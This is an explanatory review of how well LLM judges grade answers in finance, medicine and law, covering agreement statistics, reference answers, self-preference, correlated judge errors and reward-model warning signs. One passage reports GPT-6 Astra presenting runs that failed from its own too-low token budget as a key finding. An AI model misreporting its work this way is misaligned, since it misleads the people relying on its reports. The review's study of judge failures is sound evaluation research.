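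## LLM judges grading financial answers and investment reasoning

In several studies of financial text, LLM judges agreed with financial experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But a judge can often agree with experts and still make serious errors, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has something to check an answer against.

### The ValueBlindBench experiment

Investment decisions are hard to grade because nobody yet knows how they will turn out. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studies how LLM judges grade the reasons that other models give for such decisions. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) each made 250 cryptocurrency trading decisions. For each decision, the model received 60 price bars, each summarizing one minute of price movements, as well as the current portfolio and a set of constraints, such as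 a limit on borrowing. It then chose its trades and explained them.

Chang and colleagues added 100 control cases to these 1,000 ordinary decisions. Half were long, confident explanations with wrong reasoning. The other half were correct explanations of at most 60 tokens that cited at least three features of the situation and contained no hedging.

The judges were Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, all of which had also written some of the explanations. Claude graded each explanation three times and the other two graded it once, which made 5,500 judge calls. They scored six criteria from 1 to 5. To measure agreement, Chang and colleagues used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

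weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two judges ÷ average squared difference expected by chance).

A disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. The reported figure is the average over the three pairs of judges.

Chang and colleagues set rules for what they could publish before collecting any scores, so they could not relax them after seeing the results. With a kappa of at least 0.4, they could report a result. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they could report only a problem with the method, and below 0.2 they could not publish a ranking.

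| Criterion | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Coherence of actions | 0.935 |
| Alignment with risk | 0.883 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.791 |
| Position sizing | 0.763 |
| Use of information | 0.604 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.202 |
| Overall score | 0.717 |

### How a high average hid a failed criterion

The overall kappa of 0.717 easily passed the test, but the judges barely agreed on whether a model had respected its limits. This disagreement has little effect on the overall score because each criterion contributes only a sixth of it. Suppose two judges give an explanation 4 on five criteria, but one gives it 5 for awareness of constraints and the other gives it 3. Their averages are 4.17 and 3.83. Chang and colleagues rounded these averages to whole numbers before calculating kappa, so both become 4 and the judges appear to agree perfectly.

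Kappa can be low because judges interpret a criterion differently, or because they give almost every answer the same score. Chang and colleagues tested whether the wording was at fault by rewriting the instructions for this criterion. To earn a 5, an explanation now had to calculate the cash, positions and borrowing and compare them with the limits. GPT-5.5 regraded 120 explanations, and its average score for the criterion fell by 0.42 points. Claude had ranked first under the vague wording, but Qwen ranked first under the new one. Explanations had apparently earned credit under the old wording for mentioning the limits, whether or not they checked them. Only one judge regraded the explanations, so the test does not show whether judges would agree more under the new wording.

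### Rankings that depended on the judge

All three judges ranked Claude first overall, and it stayed first when Chang and colleagues removed Claude's own grades. The other three models' average scores differed by less than 0.03 points, and removing Claude's grades reversed their order. (The rank correlation between the two four-model rankings was 0.2, the value produced when first place stays the same and the other three places reverse.) Scores from a fourth judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed no significant difference between Qwen and Gemini.

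A single judge would also have produced findings that the panel did not support. Chang and colleagues made 36 comparisons between pairs of models on individual criteria. With Claude as the only judge, 27 of the differences were statistically significant, but only 18 of these were also significant for the panel. With Gemini as the only judge, 19 were significant, and 12 of these were also significant for the panel.

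Rankings are more stable when the models differ more in quality. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) covers AI agents that build financial models in spreadsheets. A second judge from a competing company gave exactly the same score as the first in only 73.5% of cases and was stricter overall, but the rank correlation implies that the two judges ordered about 26 of the 28 pairs of agents the same way.

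### Short but correct explanations

In ValueBlindBench, the judges gave the ordinary explanations an average of 4.35 points out of 5. They gave the long, confident, wrong ones an average of 1.44, so they were not simply rewarding confident prose. But they gave the short, correct ones an average of only 1.54, almost as low as the wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for explanations under about 60 tokens, but their other results suggest that length alone is not the cause. Gemini wrote 84% of its ordinary explanations in under 60 tokens, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. If every short explanation lost 2.81 points, Gemini's average should have been more than two points lower than GPT-5.5's.

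Something else about the control texts must therefore matter. Their lack of hedging could have lowered their scores for handling uncertainty, but that is one of six criteria and can reduce the average by at most 0.67 points. They may also have left out position sizes or limits that judges were instructed to look for. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a preference for a certain style from one for explanations that cover every criterion. In either case, a model trained on these scores would probably learn to write fuller explanations without necessarily making better decisions.

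The experiment's setting is narrow, since an hour of cryptocurrency prices is very different from the filings and years of results behind a typical company valuation. All three authors work for Blossom AI, an AI-finance company. They had no labels showing which decisions turned out well, and no experts graded the explanations. The kappa of 0.717 is therefore evidence that the judges gave similar scores, but not that those scores were valid.

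### Judges compared with financial experts

Other researchers have compared judges with experts, usually with better results. The experts in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* reviewed 460 graded cases. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 checklist items for research reports. Experts in *AgenticFinBench* (2026) chose the better of two answers, and those in *PRBench* (2025) decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met a list of criteria.

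| Study | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 84.8% (kappa 0.69) | 81.1% (kappa 0.62) |
| *AgenticFinBench* | 73.3% | 71% |
| *PRBench* | kappa 0.54 to 0.61 | kappa 0.59 |

Experts, like the PhraseBank's annotators, have personal quirks. A judge that reproduces only their shared view can therefore agree with them more than they agree with each other, without being more skilled than they are. If the shared view is mistaken, for example because all the experts are too impressed by polished reports, the judge will reproduce the mistake.

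Some published figures for agreement between LLM judges and experts measure something else. Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, present CNFinBench, a set of 29 types of financial task, and report a mean kappa of 0.74 between experts and LLM judges. According to the appendix, however, three financial professionals rated a sample of outputs for each judge, and the kappa is the average agreement between pairs of these professionals. The appendix gives a range of 0.64 to 0.84, but the values in its table start at 0.58 and average about 0.72.

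The CNFinBench figures are evidence that the three professionals agreed with each other, not that they agreed with the judges. Their agreement would be perfect even if they all rejected every verdict. *FinReasoning* (2026) also calculates kappa between two experts who mark a judge's verdicts as valid or invalid. In a design like this, the share of verdicts the experts accept is more informative than kappa.

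*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' ratings with human ratings on 4,500 answers to questions about SEC filings. The judges received a reference answer, the key points and the relevant passages. The table shows how closely their ratings agreed with the human ones.

| Judge | One document | Comparing companies | Tracking one company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
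| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Weighted combination | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest agreement with the human ratings, then reported agreement with those same ratings. They do not describe a separate test set, so the last row may be too high, though probably only slightly, since each task has 1,500 answers and just three weights that add up to one. On two of the tasks, GPT-5 alone did almost as well as the combination. But it was the worst judge on questions about a single document, and a developer who had tested it only on comparisons between companies would have overestimated its agreement on those questions by about ten points.

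Percentages like these can be misleading without a correction for chance. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched human choices in 83.6% of comparisons on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.46. The problem is probably smaller for Fin-RATE. If the human ratings of company comparisons had the same mix of labels as the full benchmark results, chance agreement on the four possible labels would be about 29%, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.86.

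The correction makes more difference for *Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which built AI advisers that imitate the managers of real investment funds. Its LLM judge ranked five memos by how closely they matched the manager's published commentary, and chose the better of two conversations with an investor. Five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience each did ten examples of each task. They picked the same top memo as the judge 52.7% of the time, against 20% by chance, and the same conversation 78.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. Correcting for those chance rates gives kappas of about 0.41 and 0.57. With only 150 human judgments per task, each percentage could easily be off by six to eight points.

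### Questions the judge cannot answer

Fin-RATE gave its judges reference answers, while ValueBlindBench did not. This could explain why some judges do so much better than others, but the two studies differ in many other ways. A fairer test would have the same judge grade the same answers with and without a reference.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduces BFF-Bench, a benchmark for which financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years and pays $21,000 in three instalments. The reference answer spreads the cost evenly at $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it must record a further $4,875 as owed. An answer could be fluent about leases and still get this amount wrong.

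Six language models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, and the financial professionals graded those from BFF-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives their kappa with the human graders, split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

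| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Part of the gap between these questions and the ones they could answer could come from different proportions of correct answers, which affect kappa. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, where the judge always chose between one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. A human reference raised these figures to 0.92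 and 0.83.

Asking GPT-4o to write its own reference answer before judging lowered its kappa in the second test from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer, presumably because it then compared both answers with its own mistake.

References help because they are correct, regardless of who wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked nearly as well as human references, with an average kappa of 0.61 across the five judges, compared with 0.69. The average was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error, so a subtly wrong reference was worse than none. Such errors are a practical risk. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

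The experiment may overstate the benefit of references, because the human graders of BFF-Bench used the same references as the judge. If a reference was too narrow, both the graders and the judge could have rejected a valid alternative. The models also date from 2024, and today's models could probably answer many more of these questions. However, the weakness would remain for questions that even developers' best models get wrong, and developers often want judges for those questions.

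### What a judge can check

Judges can misgrade answers even when they have a reference. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), three judge set-ups graded 330 answers with the correct answer in the prompt. On the stricter of two measures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade 68.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.2%. The judge still has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing and decide whether a missing detail matters. *Fund2Persona* used the manager's real commentary as a reference for ranking the memos, but people can reasonably disagree about which memo is closest to it.

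In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, the judge agreed with the expert consensus on spreadsheet models less often as the work became less mechanical. It matched the consensus in 91.2% of cases on the most mechanical aspects, 85.0% on the assumptions behind a model and 82.9% on the valuation. Unlike a formula, an assumption such as the growth rate for the next ten years can't be checked by tracing cells in the spreadsheet.

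ValueBlindBench does not contradict this pattern, although its judges agreed least on constraints, the criterion that arithmetic could most easily settle. The original instructions did not require any arithmetic, and evidence helps only if the judge uses it. A vague criterion lets the judge grade the wording instead. The judges agreed closely on coherence, for which they had no reference, but nobody checked whether those scores were right, so this agreement does not count against the explanation either.

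### Outcomes that arrive late

An investment's outcome can be a misleading reference for grading the decision behind it. Chang and colleagues point out that a sound long-term investment can look wrong for two quarters and right after five years, while a bad short-term trade can make money by accident.

A simple calculation shows how slowly returns reveal skill. Suppose a manager beats the market by two percentage points a year on average, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of ten points. After *n* independent years, the expected t-statistic is

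(2 ÷ 10) × √n.

This skilled manager's t-statistic would take 100 years to reach 2, the usual threshold for significance. After five years, the manager still has about a one-in-three chance of being behind the market.

Validating a judge against returns is difficult for the same reason. If its grades had a correlation of 0.05 with later returns, a researcher would need about 1,600 independent decisions for the expected t-statistic to reach 2. ValueBlindBench has 1,000 ordinary decisions, and many are not independent because they share market conditions. For long-term investments, developers would probably have replaced both the judge and the models before enough returns had accumulated. A statistical audit can estimate a judge's error rate from a sample of trusted labels, but here those labels do not exist yet.

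Experts cannot know how an investment will turn out either, and years of experience may have given them little clear feedback on which of their judgments were good. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should treat a panel of experts as another measuring instrument to test, not as the truth. This is reasonable for predictions about returns but too sweeping for other parts of an investment case, because an expert can check today whether a trade exceeds a borrowing limit or whether a profit figure matches the company's filing.

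Researchers can therefore grade the prediction separately from the claims that can already be checked. *FinTradeBench* (2026) moves toward this by having its judge check facts against the evidence available at the time of the question, instead of against a reference answer. Such a judge could catch an invented profit figure, but it could not determine whether an accurate account of the evidence led to a good investment.

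Another option is to use an outcome that is known sooner than long-term returns. Park and colleagues tested whether their *Fund2Persona* advisers could predict if a manager would increase, keep or reduce each of a fund's ten largest holdings, which funds disclose every quarter. The advisers were right 44.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a rule that assumed no trading, and the difference was not statistically significant. This test also measures only resemblance to the manager, so an adviser that perfectly copied a bad manager would get full marks.

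## LLM judges compared with experts in medicine and law

Medicine and law, like finance, have their own vocabularies and standards, so an answer that no practitioner would accept can still satisfy an outsider. Some LLM judges of medical answers have agreed with clinicians about as often as the clinicians agreed with each other, but a judge of advice on diet and mental health did worse. In a Polish law examination, an LLM judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to papers that the official committee gave 8 to 37.

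### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. Ten lay people per field also chose between the answers. GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged each pair of answers twice, once with a standard prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert.

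| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The judge agreed with lay people more often than with experts. Telling it to act as an expert slightly increased its agreement with experts and slightly reduced its agreement with lay people.

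The study is smaller than the number of participants suggests. The judge's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, as we would expect if the researchers compared its 25 verdicts in each field with one combined human verdict per question. If so, acting as an expert made the judge agree with the experts on just one more question in each field, and the 64% has a margin of error of about 19 points. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts (p < 0.0001), but a gap of four or five questions out of 25 is too small to produce that result. They presumably counted each participant's choices as separate evidence, although everyone in a field answered the same questions.

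The participants and the judge also compared the answers on narrower points, such as accuracy and clarity, but each comparison used only about ten questions. When the judge acted as an expert, its agreement with the psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%, which probably means they agreed on three fewer questions.

In the written explanations, one dietitian rejected an answer for playing down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge's explanations often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers. The judge also tended to treat a detailed answer as a clear one, while the experts often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a patient. The explanations are weaker evidence of the judge's reasons than of the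 experts', because the program asked GPT-4 to explain its choice only after it had chosen.

### How much agreement is possible

Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can do. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority's answer with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For the dietitians' 75%, *p* is about 85%, so a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with an individual dietitian that often, which is the highest rate any judge could reach.

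This calculation assumes that all the questions are equally contentious. If the dietitians were unanimous on half the questions and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 75% of the time, but the ceiling would fall to 75%. The true ceiling is therefore between 75% and 85%. A typical dietitian would also match the majority verdict between 75% and 85% of the time, so the judge's 64% falls short whether the researchers compared it with individual dietitians or with their combined verdict.

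On some medical tasks the ceiling is much lower. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, cite two large benchmarks on which LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. On HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between model and physician, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. (A value of 1 means perfect agreement.)

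Matching clinicians at this level is a modest achievement, because a single clinician's rating is such a noisy standard. Researchers can get a better one by averaging several ratings. If the ratings of individual clinicians have a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* clinicians:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If MedHELM's 0.43 is the reliability of a single clinician's ratings, averaging the ratings of three clinicians would raise it to 0.69, and averaging five would raise it to 0.79. Averaging does not remove mistakes the whole profession shares.

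### How many medical studies checked their judges

Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies, 13 of which involved no human evaluators, so at most 36 can have validated their judge against clinicians. The number may be lower, because in some of the 36 the experts created reference outputs instead of rating the same answers as the judge. These 36 studies had a median of three experts.

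A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. In the studies that reported human validation, judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, though agreement varied considerably by task. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well judges perform in the studies that didn't report validation.

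In the 49-study review, agreement between LLM judges and experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for less structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so only the general trend is informative. Part of the trend must come from the experts, who disagree more with each other about complex cases. The results for financial spreadsheets were similar, with the judge doing best on the most mechanical aspects.

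### The Polish procurement examination

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. Its entrance examination gives lawyers two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, after the human candidates had finished. The official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then marked the same judgments using criteria from the committee's documents.

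The committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, all below the pass mark of 50. The LLM judge gave them 88, 90 and 85. The table shows the average marks for the three scripts.

| Criterion | Maximum | Committee | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 28.0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| Logic | 10 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
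| Language and style | 10 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100 | 25.0 | 87.7 |

More than three-quarters of the gap comes from legal provisions and facts. Bielik cited only provisions already mentioned in the case description and dated its judgment before the appeal. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and, in the committee's view, invented a legal problem that the case did not contain. The LLM judge nevertheless gave each of the three scripts 28 out of 30 for its use of the law.

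The judge's ranking was not much more accurate than its marks. The committee's totals were 29 points apart, while the judge's were only five points apart, and the judge put Claude ahead of GPT-4.1. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every mark would therefore not have corrected the grades.

GPT-4o could handle the mechanical parts of such cases. In a separate test on 101 appeals, it extracted yes-or-no facts, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal, with an average accuracy of 97.7%. A developer who validated it only on this task would have had little warning of how it would grade a judgment.

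Three scripts are too few to estimate how far off such a judge would usually be. The committee probably knew that language models had written the scripts and may have been stricter as a result. No second committee marked them. The judge did not grade any human candidates' scripts, so it may be equally generous to people. But strictness alone can't explain the difference on legal provisions, since citing an article that does not exist is an error by any examiner's standard.

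### Missing knowledge

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o did not know Polish procurement law well enough to tell a real article from an invented one. In the financial studies, a correct reference answer helped most when the judge could not answer the question itself. Karp and colleagues write that GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it marked the scripts. If so, ignorance would not be the full explanation. However, their step-by-step description of the set-up mentions only the criteria and the scripts.

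Law may also be harder to check than medicine. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, point out that medical claims rest on fairly stable biological facts, while a legal claim can be true in one country and false in another, or become false when a parliament repeals a statute. A repeal is a clear case of concept shift because it makes a previously correct answer wrong.

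Molfetta and colleagues gave models legal or medical questions with source texts, some of them subtly altered, for example by changing the date on which a rule took effect. Correct sources reliably helped with medical questions, but with legal ones the models had difficulty distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones, and larger models were more likely to rely on false but authoritative text. Because these models were answering questions rather than grading answers, it is an inference that a judge would be as easily misled by a made-up citation in a script. The marks for Claude's script are consistent with that inference.

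### Lay standards

A judge can have the relevant facts and still apply the wrong standard. The psychologist who objected to the premature diagnosis was concerned about both its accuracy and how patients react to such diagnoses. A reference answer listing the symptoms of the condition would not have given the judge a reason to penalise the premature diagnosis.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned lay standards in training, because most of the people whose preferences shape such models are not specialists. This would explain the judge's closer agreement with lay people, but a simpler explanation could also account for it: GPT-4 and the lay people both preferred longer or more detailed answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need pairs of answers that are equal in length and detail, where only one answer meets professional standards.

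The Polish committee's reaction shows how persuasive professional style can be. At first the scripts seemed legally valid to its members too, and the judge's marks resemble that first impression, but the members changed their minds when they read the scripts closely.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that models from one family share training data and therefore have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a GPT judge may approve a medical error that GPT models typically make. In 27 of the 49 studies they reviewed, all the judges were GPT models, and only two studies tested whether a judge favoured its own output. The warning is plausible, but they don't measure how often this happens.

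They add that standard agreement statistics cannot distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance. This is true of agreement between models. A comparison with clinicians can expose a shared error if the clinicians recognise it, but overall agreement may still be high. Suppose clinicians find errors in 25 of 100 answers. The judge catches 20 of them and raises no false alarms, but misses five that it would have made itself. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.86, even though the judge has missed every error of one kind, which could be recommending a dangerous dose.

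The Polish results are some evidence against a blind spot limited to one model family. GPT-4o was no more generous to GPT-4.1 than to Claude, and it gave Bielik nearly as many points. All three models could still share a weakness with GPT-4o, such as mistaking a plausible citation for a relevant one. Researchers have also found correlated errors among judges from different developers, so replacing a GPT judge with another company's model may not be enough to avoid them.

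### Current models and their own work

The judge models in the dietetics and law studies are now old. Today's models probably know more about Polish procurement law and are better at looking up whether an article exists, which should reduce errors caused by missing knowledge. The other problems may not have shrunk. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers and were sometimes more biased.

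Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tests did not measure how well the models grade work, but a model that cannot meet a standard may also have trouble recognising work that does.

A model could prefer its own work because it recognises the style, or because the beliefs that led to a mistake also make the result look good. An example from an earlier round of these tests suggests how the second could happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer had produced a simple one. If the model added the clutter because it believed more information was better, it would probably grade the designer's chart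 as incomplete.

In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too low a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge with the same misunderstanding could score the report highly for its striking result, and a second judge that read only the report might be unable to detect the mistake.

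## Checking a judge before trusting it in a new domain

Suppose a developer has validated a judge on general chat and now wants it to grade 10,000 financial reports written by a language model. Checking the judge's own outputs for warning signs costs very little and can reveal that the judge is unreliable. But the developer has to pay experts to label a sample of the reports to establish that the judge is accurate.

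### The energy score

If the judge is a reward model, one possible warning sign is the energy score, which LeVine and colleagues borrowed from research on classifiers. For two answers with rewards r0 and r1, it is

energy = −log(e^r0 + e^r1).

A classifier's raw score for a class tends to rise as an input looks more like that class's training examples, so an input with low scores for every class is probably unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues apply this idea to reward models by treating the two answers being compared as the classes and their rewards as the scores. Low rewards for both answers give a high energy score, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The researchers chose the energy score because it requires only the rewards, and developers do not always release a reward model's training data.

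They tested the energy score on the translated prompts and summaries that had lowered their reward model's accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar pair gets a higher energy than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of familiar pairs wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Translated text | AUROC | False alarms |
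|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

These error rates are too high for most practical uses. Among 9,000 familiar pairs and 1,000 with translated summaries, the score would catch 950 of the unfamiliar pairs but wrongly flag about 6,400 familiar ones, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. The score also worked better on heavily altered text than on mildly altered text, although the mild changes were the ones that made the reward model overconfident.

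The formula has a deeper weakness. Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves the training penalty unchanged, but the energy becomes

−log(e^(r0 + c) + e^(r1 + c)) = −log(e^r0 + e^r1) − c.

Rewards of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.1. Adding a constant c of 5 to both rewards lowers the energy to −7.1, but the implied preference for the better answer stays at 88%. Bradley–Terry training lets c differ from prompt to prompt, so the developer can't correct for it by moving a single threshold. If a reward model gave higher scores to all answers about bonds than to answers about travel, the bond answers would have lower energy and so look more familiar.

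Reward levels vary a great deal in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six open reward models on a dataset where people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. Three of the six had been trained on ratings, which penalises a wrong level, so the freedom in the formula cannot be the whole explanation. The levels also contain some real information. On a related dataset, subtracting each prompt's average reward before selecting the highest-scoring answers made the selection worse for all six models. That information may be why the energy score does better than chance.

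The energy score also doesn't separate unfamiliar answers from bad ones, because it is always within 0.7 of the negative of the higher reward. Two sloppy chat answers with rewards of −3 and −4 have an energy of 2.7, so they would look much less familiar than two polished financial reports with rewards of 2 and 0.

### Agreement between judges

A useful warning sign would indicate which financial reports the judge is likely to get wrong, since the developer already knows that these reports differ from chat. One candidate is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting point. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores for the same answer. Five scores between 2.9 and 3.1 would suggest that the answer is similar to the models' training data, while five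 scores spread from 0 to 6 would suggest that it isn't.

Arbitrary reward levels can distort this measure too. If one model scores all bond answers three points higher than the others do, the standard deviation rises even though the models rank the answers the same way. Comparing how far each model scores one answer above another avoids the problem. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model trained to output a range of plausible scores.

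Warning signs can also conflict. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), more conservative training of a language model moved its answers closer to the reward models' training data, but disagreement within the ensemble rose. A developer who measured only distance from the training data would have concluded that the risk was falling.

Low disagreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy because they may share a mistake. If they all learned from chat preferences that favoured a cheerful tone, they may all give a high score to a report that leaves out the bad news.

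LLM judges have the same problem when developers combine their votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited four Qwen3 judges and four MiniMax judges. They formed juries by asking one judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. They estimated the correlation between the votes' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax juries.

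Because errors were correlated across votes, larger juries were hardly more accurate. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is an odd example, because a majority of independent votes is less accurate than a single vote when each is right less than half the time. The audit's predictions are better evidence of the correlation. On LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the correlation missed by 0.8 points.

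Correlated errors reduce the benefit of majority voting. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, applying both formulas gives a five-vote majority an accuracy of 94% if the votes are independent and 81% if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as

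k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so unanimous answers were 91% accurate. That is far better than the panel's average, but nine independent judges who all agreed would almost certainly be right. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

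More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker open models and three Gemini models made the panel's errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority verdict from 93.3% to 91.5%.

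None of these tests used financial reports, but they show why an agreement threshold, such as ValueBlindBench's publication rules, can screen out unreliable results without establishing that the rest are correct.

A developer can detect some of a judge's mistakes without labels by swapping the order of the two answers it compares. If the verdict changes and one answer really is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Even the most recent MiniMax judge in the audit changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, so its average error rate over the two orders was at least 7.35%. The true rate could be much higher, because this test cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes in both orders.

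### Concept shift and unlabelled text

Suppose an accounting rule changes in January, and a way of recording leases that was correct in December becomes wrong. The language model keeps writing the same kind of report. The judge's scores, the energy score and the disagreement within a panel depend only on the texts, so their distributions stay the same while the judge's accuracy falls.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument for why monitoring only the input X cannot detect a change in the correct labels when the distribution of X stays the same. Any statistic that uses only X is a function T(X), so if the distribution of X has not changed, neither has the distribution of T(X).

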